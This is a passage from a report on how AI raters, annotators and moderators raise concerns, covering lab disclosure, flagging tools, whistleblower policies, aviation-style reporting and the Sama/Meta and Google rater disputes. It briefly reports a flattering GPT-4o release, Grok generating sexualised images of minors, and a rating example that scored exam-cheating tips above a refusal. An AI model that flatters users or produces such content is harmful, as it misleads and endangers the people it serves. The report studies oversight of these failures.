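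### What labs and researchers disclose

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Google scored zero on the same three questions as Anthropic, all about human-made data and the people who produce it.

Google answered that details of its training data could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate that data. On working conditions, it referred to guidelines it had helped to develop with the non-profit Partnership on AI, which include pay above the local living wage and "clear and regular communication mechanisms with workers". The researchers gave no points because Google did not say what happens to the people who work on its main model. Their example of a sufficient answer lists a country, an hourly wage and a few protections, which would be of little use to an attacker. They would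 also have awarded the point for labour practices if Google had said that it did not know what those practices were.

Academic papers are more open, but they leave out much of what readers need to judge the ratings. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model in *Who Annotates in NLP?* to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model had been about as reliable as a human reader in a test on 41 other papers.

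| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Studies that used people to evaluate a model's output reported fewer details than studies that used them to build a dataset. Someone deciding on a release would most want to rely on the evaluations, but often can't tell from the paper whether the raters had any training. The papers are not a random sample, however, and researchers may not have neglected the details they left out.

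### Which barriers the reasons for secrecy justify

Labs and vendors have good reasons for some of their secrecy. Guidelines can reveal what a lab is trying to build, and vendors compete fiercely for the same few customers. Bort (2025), in *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*, reports Scale's claim that a former sales employee took more than 100 confidential documents to Mercor. But the documents concerned Scale's strategy for its customers, which a rater would be unlikely to see.

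Leaks of personal data are a danger too, but an NDA does little against hackers. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* describes at least seven class actions over a breach that allegedly exposed contractors' own recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots. In another lawsuit against Mercor, a contractor alleges that managers and reviewers encouraged workers to use real data from their other employers with the source removed or slightly changed. When he wrote more cautiously to protect confidential information, reviewers called his work too short and vague, according to Law in Action.

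| Reason for secrecy | What it justifies | What it does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and rivals | Keeping guidelines and client lists from competitors | Stopping a rater from warning the lab |
| Users' privacy | Forbidding workers to share conversations | Forbidding them to describe a fault in general terms |
| Attacks on training data | Withholding exact sources and instructions | Withholding wages, countries and protections |
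| Unbiased ratings | Hiding which model wrote which answer | Hiding the purpose of the project |
| Catching cheats | Keeping detection methods secret | Suspending people without a reason or an appeal |

Hiding the model's name is the easiest of these to defend, because a rater who knows that an answer comes from Google may score it too high or too low. But a lab can hide its name and still hear about a rater's concern. She could report the task number and describe the problem in a sentence, and the vendor's software could forward the report without telling her which lab receives it. The report wouldn't need to include any of the user's conversation, because the lab already has it.

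The more serious objection is that somebody has to read the reports, and many will be mistaken or describe faults the lab already knows about. Suppose 10,000 contractors each send one report a month, and each report takes ten minutes to assess. Reading them would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly ten full-time employees. A lab that pays for 10,000 contractors could afford to hire them, though a small vendor could not.

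## Which reporting channels inside the companies have worked?

In the clearest success on record, red-teamers heard GPT-4o imitate users' voices, and OpenAI acted on the finding and published it. There is no comparable public case involving a rater or annotator at a vendor. Labs have set up flagging tools, escalation logs and anonymous hotlines, but they have published almost nothing about what happened to the concerns workers raised through them.

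A channel has worked if a worker's concern reached someone able to act, a change followed, and nobody punished the worker. OpenAI's staff testers raised doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o with the people deciding on its release, who released it anyway, so that channel failed. The test is a little unfair to labs, because some concerns are mistaken and shouldn't lead to changes. But a channel that has handled hundreds of reports should have led to at least a few changes.

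### Skips, flags and escalation queues

A skip button lets a rater avoid a task but usually doesn't record why. If a lab sees only the number of skips, it can't tell whether a rater skipped an answer because it was dangerous or because they ran out of time.

Raters can explain their reasons in a comment field, but this only helps if they have time to write them and somebody reads them. Escalation should work better because it sends the task to a person. OpenAI told Project Lily's contractors to escalate tasks with possible safety concerns, though the leaked documents don't show what happened to those tasks.

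Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025), which summarises Business Insider's investigation, says xAI later told workers to report illegal content directly to their managers as well as quarantine it with the company's flagging tool. The tool alone may not have been getting the material to the right people, or xAI's lawyers may have wanted a faster route.

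If the tool worked as the workers described, it kept individual items out of Grok's training. It would have done little to reduce demand for such material or Grok's ability to produce it, unless somebody also counted the flags and looked for a pattern. Months later, users were getting sexualised pictures of minors from Grok. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* quotes a post from Grok's account acknowledging "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's explanation of its maker's failures is weak evidence of what went wrong.

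xAI does now report a great deal of material to the authorities. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, xAI (2026) stated that it had sent more than 135,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2025, and had already sent another 127,000 in 2026. The centre had received no reports involving generative AI from xAI in 2024. The increase is large even though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the letter gives xAI's total. Some of the reports may have begun with a worker's flag, but software and users' complaints could also account for them.

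xAI's tool probably got concerns to someone who could act, and no worker has publicly described being punished for using it. It is unknown whether the tool changed anything beyond the training data.

### A direct line to the people who set the task

The best evidence on how a reporting channel affects annotators' work comes from IBM. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year, from May 2024. Both groups talked with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. They had to ask hard questions, check which documents were relevant and correct the chatbot's replies, so that IBM could use the conversations to test other models.

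Seven of the annotators worked at IBM. They could reach the researchers by email, on Slack or in video calls, and got immediate, personal replies. The other 40 worked for an outside annotation company and could ask questions only through its representative, who met the researchers once a week. The researchers sent their answers back in batches, and the representative decided how to pass them on.

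In a small pilot, the two groups produced similar work, which was too easy for the chatbot. The researchers then gave both groups feedback and clearer instructions but held meetings only with the internal annotators.

| Average per conversation | Pilot, through the vendor | Pilot, direct contact | Main task, through the vendor | Main task, direct contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
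| Replies corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Document searches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

Both groups improved, but the one with direct contact improved much more. A good part of the gap is due to longer conversations. The internal annotators corrected about 92% of the chatbot's replies and the external ones about 71%, a smaller difference than seven corrections against three. Longer conversations are still useful to IBM because the later questions are harder for models.

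IBM's reviewers accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's. The vendor had rejected 309 of the external group's 800 conversations before this review, so about 42% of the 800 would have passed both checks if the conversations IBM reviewed were typical of those the vendor passed.

The lack of feedback from the external annotators matters more for safety. The researchers received none from them on the tutorials, even though they met the vendor's representative every week. Yet many of the faults in the external annotators' conversations came from difficulties that the internal annotators had raised directly, such as how to find a varied enough set of passages. The researchers learnt about these difficulties only from the internal group, whose comments they used to improve the videos and guidelines for everyone.

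For confusing instructions, the direct line passes the test because the concerns reached the people who wrote the tutorials, the tutorials changed, and there is no sign that anyone suffered for speaking up. It also suggests that a lab that can't talk to 10,000 contractors could still give a few of them direct access and use what they report to help the rest.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from communication. IBM paid its internal annotators by the hour but paid the external ones only for accepted conversations, which gave them a reason to hurry. Most of the internal annotators had at least five years' experience, while two-thirds of the external ones who answered a survey had less than three. The internal annotators also did the reviewing and may have preferred their own group's style. To check for this, Rosenthal and colleagues looked at automatic warnings about each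 external conversation, such as a warning that the annotator had made too few corrections. About 74% of the rejected conversations had at least one warning, but so did 60% of the accepted ones, so the check doesn't rule out favouritism.

### MENLO's sessions, log and surveys

In Meta's MENLO project, native speakers rated chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. An outside vendor supplied three annotators for each variety. Meta also hired one expert annotator for each of 43 varieties, and these experts gave the researchers feedback on the guidelines, the questions and the models' answers.

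The experts could join two or three live question-and-answer sessions a week. They also had a shared escalation log where they could get the guidelines clarified and leave feedback. After each task they filled in a survey about their language and any patterns they noticed in the model's answers. The vendor's annotators had one session a week and could use the log for difficult guideline questions and unusual cases. Whitehouse and colleagues list the surveys only for the experts.

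Agreement between annotators rose after an early pilot, in which even the researchers had struggled to agree. The share of paired ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale rose from 75% in the pilot to 80% in the finished dataset. In the five pilot languages, agreement on whether the tone suited the local culture rose from 75% to 84%, although in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. Agreement on local facts stayed at 78%.

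The researchers had also rewritten the questions and guidelines, built a new annotation tool and tested annotators before hiring them. Any of these changes could explain the higher agreement. Agreement is an odd measure of a reporting channel anyway, because an annotator who spots a danger everyone else missed will lower it.

Neither MENLO nor the IBM study tested whether people would report a dangerous answer. One of MENLO's published examples shows why this needs a separate test. A Danish user asks how to read tiny notes on their wrist during an exam. The answer that gave tips scored 4 out of 5, and the one that refused and offered help with studying scored 2. Those scores make sense under guidelines that reward a helpful tone and discourage preaching. But an annotator worried about the model helping someone cheat could not have used the score to object, and would have had to raise the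 concern in the log or the survey.

MENLO's survey question about patterns is still the closest thing in either project to a request for safety-relevant knowledge. A lab could easily put the same question to vendor staff as well as experts.

### Whom the labs' policies cover

Labs have formal whistleblowing policies for serious concerns, most of them written with employees in mind. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked several labs about these policies and published answers in July 2025, followed by a second set in November (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who want to raise concerns about AI companies, has also examined the policies that are public.

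| Lab | Whom the policy covers | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "members of OpenAI's extended workforce, and anyone else providing services to OpenAI" | Yes |
| Anthropic | Its published policy is "specifically written for Anthropic employees and Board members"; in the survey, it also listed contractors, and vendors with access to its systems | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Contractors, and vendors with access to its systems, but contractors have fewer ways to report | Yes |
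| xAI | "Only applies to xAI employees" (July 2025) | No in July 2025, yes by November |

Anthropic's two descriptions may refer to different policies. The published one covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling severe risks from its models. At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a rater's protection may depend on what counts as access to the company's systems. Someone who sees Gemini's answers only on GlobalLogic's platform might not qualify.

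xAI's restriction to employees would still have covered its human data team, who worked for the company itself. But in July 2025, xAI's policy did not allow anonymous reports, and management had to approve any investigation. A worker who objected to management's decision to allow sexual material would have needed management's permission to have the objection investigated. By November xAI reported that it had changed both rules. However, it now listed only breaches of the law among the concerns covered, whereas in July it had also listed credible safety concerns.

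### OpenAI's hotline and supplier code

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) goes furthest in covering vendor staff. Its definition of a safety concern includes "unsafe AI model behavior", which is what a rater is most likely to see. OpenAI prefers people to raise such concerns in the normal course of research, product development and launches, but a contractor at Mercor doesn't attend the meetings where this happens. She can instead contact OpenAI's Compliance team or use its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets OpenAI reply without learning who sent them.

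Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject. It may decide that the right people are already dealing with it, or take the concern to senior leaders, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. So in theory, a rater's concern can bypass the vendor and reach someone able to stop a release.

The policy is less clear about where she should start. In a footnote, OpenAI tells the extended workforce to "report concerns to your primary employer first" unless they involve OpenAI employees or an emergency. The footnote is in the part about misconduct, so it may not apply to safety concerns, but a contractor could easily read it as an instruction to go to the vendor. OpenAI's deadlines are also in that part. It aims to acknowledge a report within two working days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the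 person when the review is over.

OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), last updated on 15 October, requires vendors to open their reporting channels to "temporary, agency, subcontracted, platform, remote, and other indirect or nontraditional workers". Vendors also may not "prevent or discourage any person from reporting concerns directly to OpenAI". A vendor with a confidentiality clause as broad as Claru's would have to exempt such reports to work for OpenAI.

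The code has a section on data work, including rating and red-teaming. Vendors must let workers pause, decline or escalate tasks that are psychologically unsafe or outside the agreed work, without retaliation or loss of pay they are legally owed. Vendors also can't require workers to hide concerns to meet performance targets. These rules would help a red-team contractor who finds a task unbearable, but they do less for a rater who isn't distressed but thinks the model's advice could kill someone, because dangerous output isn't a listed reason to stop or escalate.

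The code's protection against retaliation has a similar gap. It covers people who report breaches of the law or the code, and a chatbot's bad medical advice may be neither. If a vendor dropped a rater for reporting such advice to OpenAI, it would arguably violate the code's ban on discouraging reports, but the rater would have to rely on OpenAI to side with her against its supplier.

The hotline also can't help a contractor who doesn't know that her client is OpenAI, unless the vendor forwards her report.

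AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company and says it at least partly addresses 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI made for the 2024 version. But AIWI found nothing about how OpenAI monitors the system, measures its performance or reports on its use. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the system works. Without identifying any worker or revealing a trade secret, OpenAI could publish how many safety concerns came from vendor staff each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them later complained of retaliation.

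### Other official routes

Vendors' own hotlines are even harder to judge because little is public about them. The former Outlier worker who lost access for three months got the account back through a favourite manager, not through support. That case involved an account dispute rather than a safety report, but it suggests that knowing the right person may help more than using the official route.

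The Partnership on AI's guidance on data work, which Google cites, recommends regular communication with workers. A weekly call about unclear instructions would meet that recommendation even if nobody on the call could do anything about a dangerous model. IBM's external annotators had regular communication through their vendor, but it produced no feedback on the tutorials.

Contractors can also use the routes open to the public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an address where users can report safety issues and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and programmes that pay people to find security flaws. A contractor who recognised the model she was working on as Claude could write to that address if her NDA allowed it.

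### What a better channel would need

The most obvious improvement is to pay for the time it takes to write a report. If 10,000 contractors on $15 an hour each spent ten minutes a month on one, it would cost about $25,000 a month. The evidence that this would produce better reports is only indirect. IBM's hourly annotators gave useful feedback, while those paid per conversation gave none on the tutorials, but the two groups differed in many other ways. Paying per report instead would be riskier because it would encourage people to send trivial ones.

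The IBM study is also the best evidence for letting workers talk directly to the lab, although its annotators were reporting confusion rather than danger. A lab's safety team couldn't talk with every contractor, so it would need people to sort the reports first. If those people worked for the lab instead of the vendor, they wouldn't risk losing a contract by passing on bad news.

Workers also need to hear what happened to their reports, or they have little reason to report the next fault. Nobody appears to have tested this with safety reports from data workers. A short reply such as "known fault, fixed in a later version" would take little effort and reveal little, though a lab might reasonably withhold details of a weakness it had not fixed.

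A lab could look for concerns that workers don't think are worth a formal report by regularly reading a random sample of their free-text comments, with names removed before managers at the lab or the vendor see them. If one comment in 200 mentions the same problem, a sample of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one such comment, and one person could read the sample in about a day. If only one comment in 10,000 mentions the problem, the chance falls to 5%. Sampling therefore works well for finding common complaints that nobody has escalated, but workers still need a way to flag rare dangers directly to a person.

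### What aviation does differently

Confidential reporting in American aviation combines several of these features. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood when they could descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

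The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over receiving the reports. Its analysts remove identifying details, look for hazards and alert people who can fix them. NASA also publishes a newsletter and a searchable database, so pilots can see that somebody reads what they send. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

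An equivalent for AI would let a rater report to a neutral body that knew which lab was behind each task. That body could notice when workers at several vendors described the same fault, and warn other labs whose models might share it. AIWI already runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help a rater decide whether her concern is serious, but the service is not set up to collect reports and find patterns in them.

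The protection is the hardest part to copy. The aviation regulator can promise not to suspend a licence because it decides whether to suspend one. But a rater's income depends on a vendor that can stop sending her tasks, and no neutral body can order it to send more. Anonymity would help on a project with thousands of workers, but much less on one with six pharmacists, where the content of a report could easily reveal who wrote it.

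Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from reporting. NASA also warns that its voluntary reports can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs, and the same would be true of reports from raters.

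## What have the press, unions, courts and regulators achieved?

Data workers who took their concerns outside their companies have prompted lawsuits and official inquiries, and some have won better pay. But nobody has publicly traced a change in an AI product to something a data worker disclosed. In the largest case, more than a thousand people lost their jobs within seven weeks of a press investigation based on some of their accounts, though nobody has yet proved that the investigation caused the job losses.

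### What annotators saw through Meta's glasses

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees. To train its AI, Meta hired Sama, a vendor with a large office in Nairobi, to label footage from the glasses. In February 2026, annotators there told two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, that they had watched people undressing, using the toilet, having sex and handling their bank details. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," said one worker quoted in Fortune (2026).

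ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses* says the journalists spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, whose official task was to label plants, vehicles and other everyday things. Having that many sources makes the account much stronger than a single anonymous claim, though we can't tell from the number how many of them had seen intimate footage themselves.

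Meta does not deny that people look at recordings. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, quotes a spokesperson who said that Meta may review what users share with its AI to improve its products, as many other companies do, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*, workers could still see faces and personal documents. Both accounts can be true if Meta's filter sometimes fails. OpenAI admits that its own filter for ChatGPT conversations sometimes does.

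The Next Web adds that the annotators had no way to flag footage they thought was recorded without consent, and could not refuse the work without risking their jobs. If so, talking to a newspaper was one of the few ways their knowledge could have any effect.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2026 | The Swedish newspapers publish the annotators' accounts |
| Early March | Britain's data-protection regulator writes to Meta |
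| 4 March | Members of the European Parliament question the European Commission |
| March | Buyers of the glasses sue Meta in California |
| 16 April | Sama announces 1,108 redundancies because Meta has ended its contract |
| 31 August | The Californian lawsuit expands to cover bystanders |
| 10 September | Hamburg's regulator publishes a critical report on the glasses |
| 13 October | The European Data Protection Board issues a statement on smart glasses |
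| Late October | Two US senators open an inquiry |
| 9 November | Time reports that Sama is liquidating |
| 26 November | Dutch groups ask a court to halt sales |
| 24 December | Deadline for the Dutch ruling |

### Did Meta punish the annotators?

Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, but declined to say which standards Sama had breached or when it had made that assessment. Sama replied that nobody had told it about any failure, and Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to keep the work. In public, Sama's country lead was more diplomatic. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* quotes her statement that "client programmes evolve."

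Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers who had spoken out. He told reporters that the company was enforcing "standards of secrecy". Meta had not responded to the allegation when The Next Web published its article.

Retaliation is therefore an allegation, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. The redundancy notices came only 48 days after the investigation, and Meta's explanation was vague. But Meta could have had an ordinary commercial reason, or it may have decided that Sama had failed to keep users' recordings confidential. That failure would be a breach of a vendor's duties, although part of the breach would be that annotators talked to journalists. Internal records showing when Meta first considered leaving Sama would help to settle this, because a decision made before 27 February would be hard to explain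 as retaliation for the article.

Whatever Meta intended, the episode gives other data workers a strong reason to stay silent. If 30 people spoke to the newspapers, about 37 lost their jobs for each one who did. The workers who lost their jobs had six days' notice, and HapaKenya (2026) describes them as mostly AI training experts.

The jobs were also hard to replace. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by economists with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who got the training and a referral to Sama's delivery centre earned 37% more per month than the comparison group. Those who got only the training were no better off after two and a half years. Pay at the centre was about $301 a month, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. An annotator who talked to a journalist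 would be risking that income for herself and her colleagues.

### What regulators and courts have done about the glasses

Officials responded quickly to the Swedish report. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office called it "concerning" and asked Meta how it processes, stores and reviews the footage. Kenya's data-protection commissioner announced an investigation. Thirty-five members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission what it would do to make Meta comply with EU rules on consent and on sending data abroad (Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta’s smart glasses*).

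The Californian lawsuit makes the most direct use of what the annotators said. Meta had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". In their original complaint, the plaintiffs cited the Swedish reports to argue that this slogan concealed the fact that people review recordings. The August version adds bystanders, who never bought the glasses but appear in other people's footage. The plaintiffs argue that bystanders could not have agreed to a review they knew nothing about. Meta says it will fight the claims, and the case was still in progress in September. The annotators are not plaintiffs, so any money would go to buyers and bystanders.

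Hamburg's data-protection regulator examined the technology most closely. *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes its 53-page report, for which investigators took apart a first-generation pair and monitored the traffic from its phone app. They concluded that EU law generally does not allow Meta to train AI on conversations with the glasses that include other people's faces or voices. They also found that the recording light is an unreliable warning because distance, angle and sunlight can hide it.

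The investigators' own tests support these findings, so they don't depend on the annotators' word. But Meta encrypts most of the app's traffic, and the investigators could not read the memory chip. Taking the glasses apart also could not have shown them what annotators in Nairobi saw on their screens. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train* (Soares, 2026) quotes the German activist Theresia Crone, who said it is "really difficult to prove that your data was used for AI training". An annotator who has seen the footage can at least show that such material reaches annotators.

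Later actions have focused more on covert filming than on the people who review the footage. In October the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in a non-binding statement that manufacturers cannot shift their legal duties onto wearers. It also called for clear warnings during recording (The Standard, *EU watchdog says smart glasses must give 'clear warnings' when recording*). A German consumer federation sued Ray-Ban on 24 November, saying buyers did not learn that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. South Africa's regulator met Meta in September and noted that no single law governs such devices (van Rooyen, 2026, *Meta met Information Regulator over its camera glasses*).

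The US Senate inquiry is closer to the annotators' concerns. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that two Democratic senators are examining allegations that Meta trains AI on sensitive images captured without consent.

The Dutch case could affect the product soonest. Consumer and online-safety groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales, order changes to existing glasses and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The court is due to rule by 24 December. The chain Hans Anders already stopped selling the glasses in its Dutch and Belgian stores in October.

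A software update to the glasses now stops wearers from getting round the recording light by covering it, according to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*. This helps bystanders, but there is no sign that the annotators' accounts prompted it, and it doesn't limit who watches a recording afterwards.

EU law may become more favourable to Meta. Soares reports that member states back changes that would explicitly recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI. The changes would also drop an unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. If they pass, regulators may find it harder to use what annotators tell them about training data.

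### Sama in the Kenyan courts

Sama's workers had been suing it and Meta for years before the glasses. From 2019 to 2023, Sama employed content moderators in Nairobi to decide whether Facebook posts broke the rules. Moderation isn't model training, but the moderators also worked for Meta through a vendor. Their lawsuits test whether a court can hold the client responsible for people it never formally employed.

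Daniel Motaung, one of the moderators, led an attempt to form a union in 2019, and Sama dismissed him. According to Vota, who cites Time, the dismissal letter said his actions had put Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. The letter is unusually good evidence of how much a vendor can fear losing a client, though Motaung was organising workers, not reporting a product fault.

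Motaung sued in May 2022. He alleged that misleading job advertisements had drawn people into the work and that Sama and Meta had violated constitutional rights, including free association, privacy and fair pay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". In March 2023 another 43 moderators went to court, arguing that Meta benefited from their work and controlled parts of it (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026, in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*). Their number later grew to about 185.

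Meta's lawyers argued that a Kenyan employment court had no power over a company based elsewhere, and that the moderators were not Meta's employees. In April 2023 a judge ruled that the court could hear the case. The court also blocked the redundancies and, when the contractor Sama stopped paying salaries, ordered Sama to pay 184 workers their back wages, according to CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages*. In September 2024 Meta lost an appeal, so the case could go to trial.

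These are gains for workers, because a lab can no longer assume that hiring through a vendor will keep it out of a Kenyan court. But the judges have ruled only that the moderators can sue Meta there, and have not decided whether it owes them anything.

The moderators' claims are mostly about pay, dismissal and mental health. Some earned as little as $1.50 an hour. The Next Web reported that 81% of the 144 moderators who had a clinical assessment had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. That rate is very high, although moderators who came forward for an assessment may have been in worse health than the rest, and the figure alone can't show how much of the illness the work caused. A judge could award these people compensation without changing how Meta trains its models.

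More claims followed in 2026. Thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In late November, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) reported that more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability for their conditions. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, wants compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*).

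Success in court has also provoked a political reaction. Thirty-five tech workers have challenged a bill they say favours technology companies over workers. According to their petition, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises, Kenya's president announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The workers also say the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to move their investments unless the bill passed.

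#### Sama's liquidation

On 9 November 2026, Time (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating and had blamed lawsuits in a letter to its creditors. Seven months earlier, Sama had also lost its contract with Meta, its largest client, and with it the work of 1,108 people. The lawsuits might have forced Sama to close even if it had kept the contract, but it would have been better able to pay for them.

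The liquidation could make a win against Sama worth much less to the moderators, since they may have to compete with other creditors for whatever is left. So it now matters much more to them whether Meta is also liable.

Fairwork (2025), a project at the University of Oxford that scores employers on working conditions, published an assessment of Sama that included a summary of changes the company had made. Improvements won from a single vendor last only as long as the vendor does, so after the liquidation, workers who had persuaded Sama to treat them better would have to start again with their next employer.

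### Google's raters and the letter about Bard

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's products through the vendor Appen, wrote to the US Congress about Bard, Gemini's predecessor. He warned that raters had so little time to check answers that Bard could become a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Guidelines that Bloomberg obtained later that year supported his claim about the lack of time.

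Within weeks Appen, citing business conditions, dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters who had been active in the Alphabet Workers Union. The union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, and says Appen then reinstated all six with back pay. But there is no public sign that Google gave raters more time as a result, and GlobalLogic's raters were still complaining of tight time limits two years later.

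That September a group of Democrats in Congress wrote to nine technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Scale AI, about the pay and treatment of data workers. Stackhouse's letter may have helped bring the subject to the lawmakers' attention, but their questions were mainly about working conditions, and a letter from members of Congress does not oblige a company to change anything.

The same union had more success with wages. In January 2023, after a campaign by raters, Appen's workers on Google's projects got a raise from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. A year later Google ended its contract with Appen, which the union said affected at least 2,000 people. Google said the decision was part of an effort to make its use of suppliers more efficient. Because so much time had passed since the letter, it is much harder to argue that Google was retaliating for it than in Sama's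 case.

#### GlobalLogic in 2025

Raters at GlobalLogic began organising over the difference in pay between people who did the same job for different employers. One of the organisers was Ricardo Levario, the former schoolteacher who had been among the first super raters. He says he sent a whistleblower complaint to GlobalLogic's owner, Hitachi, in early 2025 and lost his job a few days later. The complaint was largely about how GlobalLogic treated its workers, and he had taken it one step up the chain, as many official policies recommend.

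In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI, in at least two rounds and without warning. Andrew Lauzon, the super rater who has described being told to ask Gemini instead of doing research, had lost his job in August. He said the company's only explanation was that the project was winding down.

Two workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, saying GlobalLogic had dismissed them, one for bringing up pay and the other for speaking up for themselves and their colleagues. A complaint starts an investigation but does not prove the claim, and the board had not ruled on either when Wired's article appeared.

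The dismissals could plausibly have been part of wider job cuts rather than retaliation. GlobalLogic had been shrinking its workforce on Google's projects since early in the year, and Wired saw internal documents suggesting that the company was using raters' work to build a system that would rate answers automatically. Such cuts would have affected organisers and other raters alike. They explain Levario's case less easily, because GlobalLogic dismissed him individually and soon after his complaint. Google again responded that the raters were not its employees.

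### What workers' associations can do

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, founded a union in Nairobi with support from Kenya's communications workers' union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Annotators and raters in Kenya have since formed the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for fair pay, proper contracts and mental health care. One of its leaders, Ephantus Kanyugi, told AFP about labelling photographs of dead people.

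A rater who sees dangerous advice once does not know whether it matters, but a workers' association with members at several vendors can find out whether others have seen the same thing. It can also speak to the press in its own name, so that no single worker has to, which makes it harder for a manager to single somebody out for retaliation. But a vendor can still end a whole project, as happened to the annotators at Sama.

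The Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers in several countries to investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find as essays, films, comics or podcasts. Milagros Miceli, whose research on annotation firms showed how rarely workers' concerns reach clients, started it in 2024 with colleagues in Germany and at an American research institute. The workers choose the questions, so the results can include matters that an outside researcher wouldn't have thought to ask about. Because the results are testimony rather than a survey, they can't show how common a problem is.

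So far the associations have contributed to safety most clearly by putting information on record. Much of what outsiders know about American raters' time limits comes from the survey that the Alphabet Workers Union ran with TechEquity, which is also the only corroboration for several of the raters' accounts. But the unions' demands are mostly about pay, contracts and health, and a lab could meet all of them and still have nobody who reads a rater's warning about a model.

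### Complaints under data-protection law

In October 2026 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed complaints against the vendor Scale AI under European data-protection law. According to The Next Web, it had already used that law against a lab, filing complaints with 11 national authorities over Meta's use of personal data to train AI.

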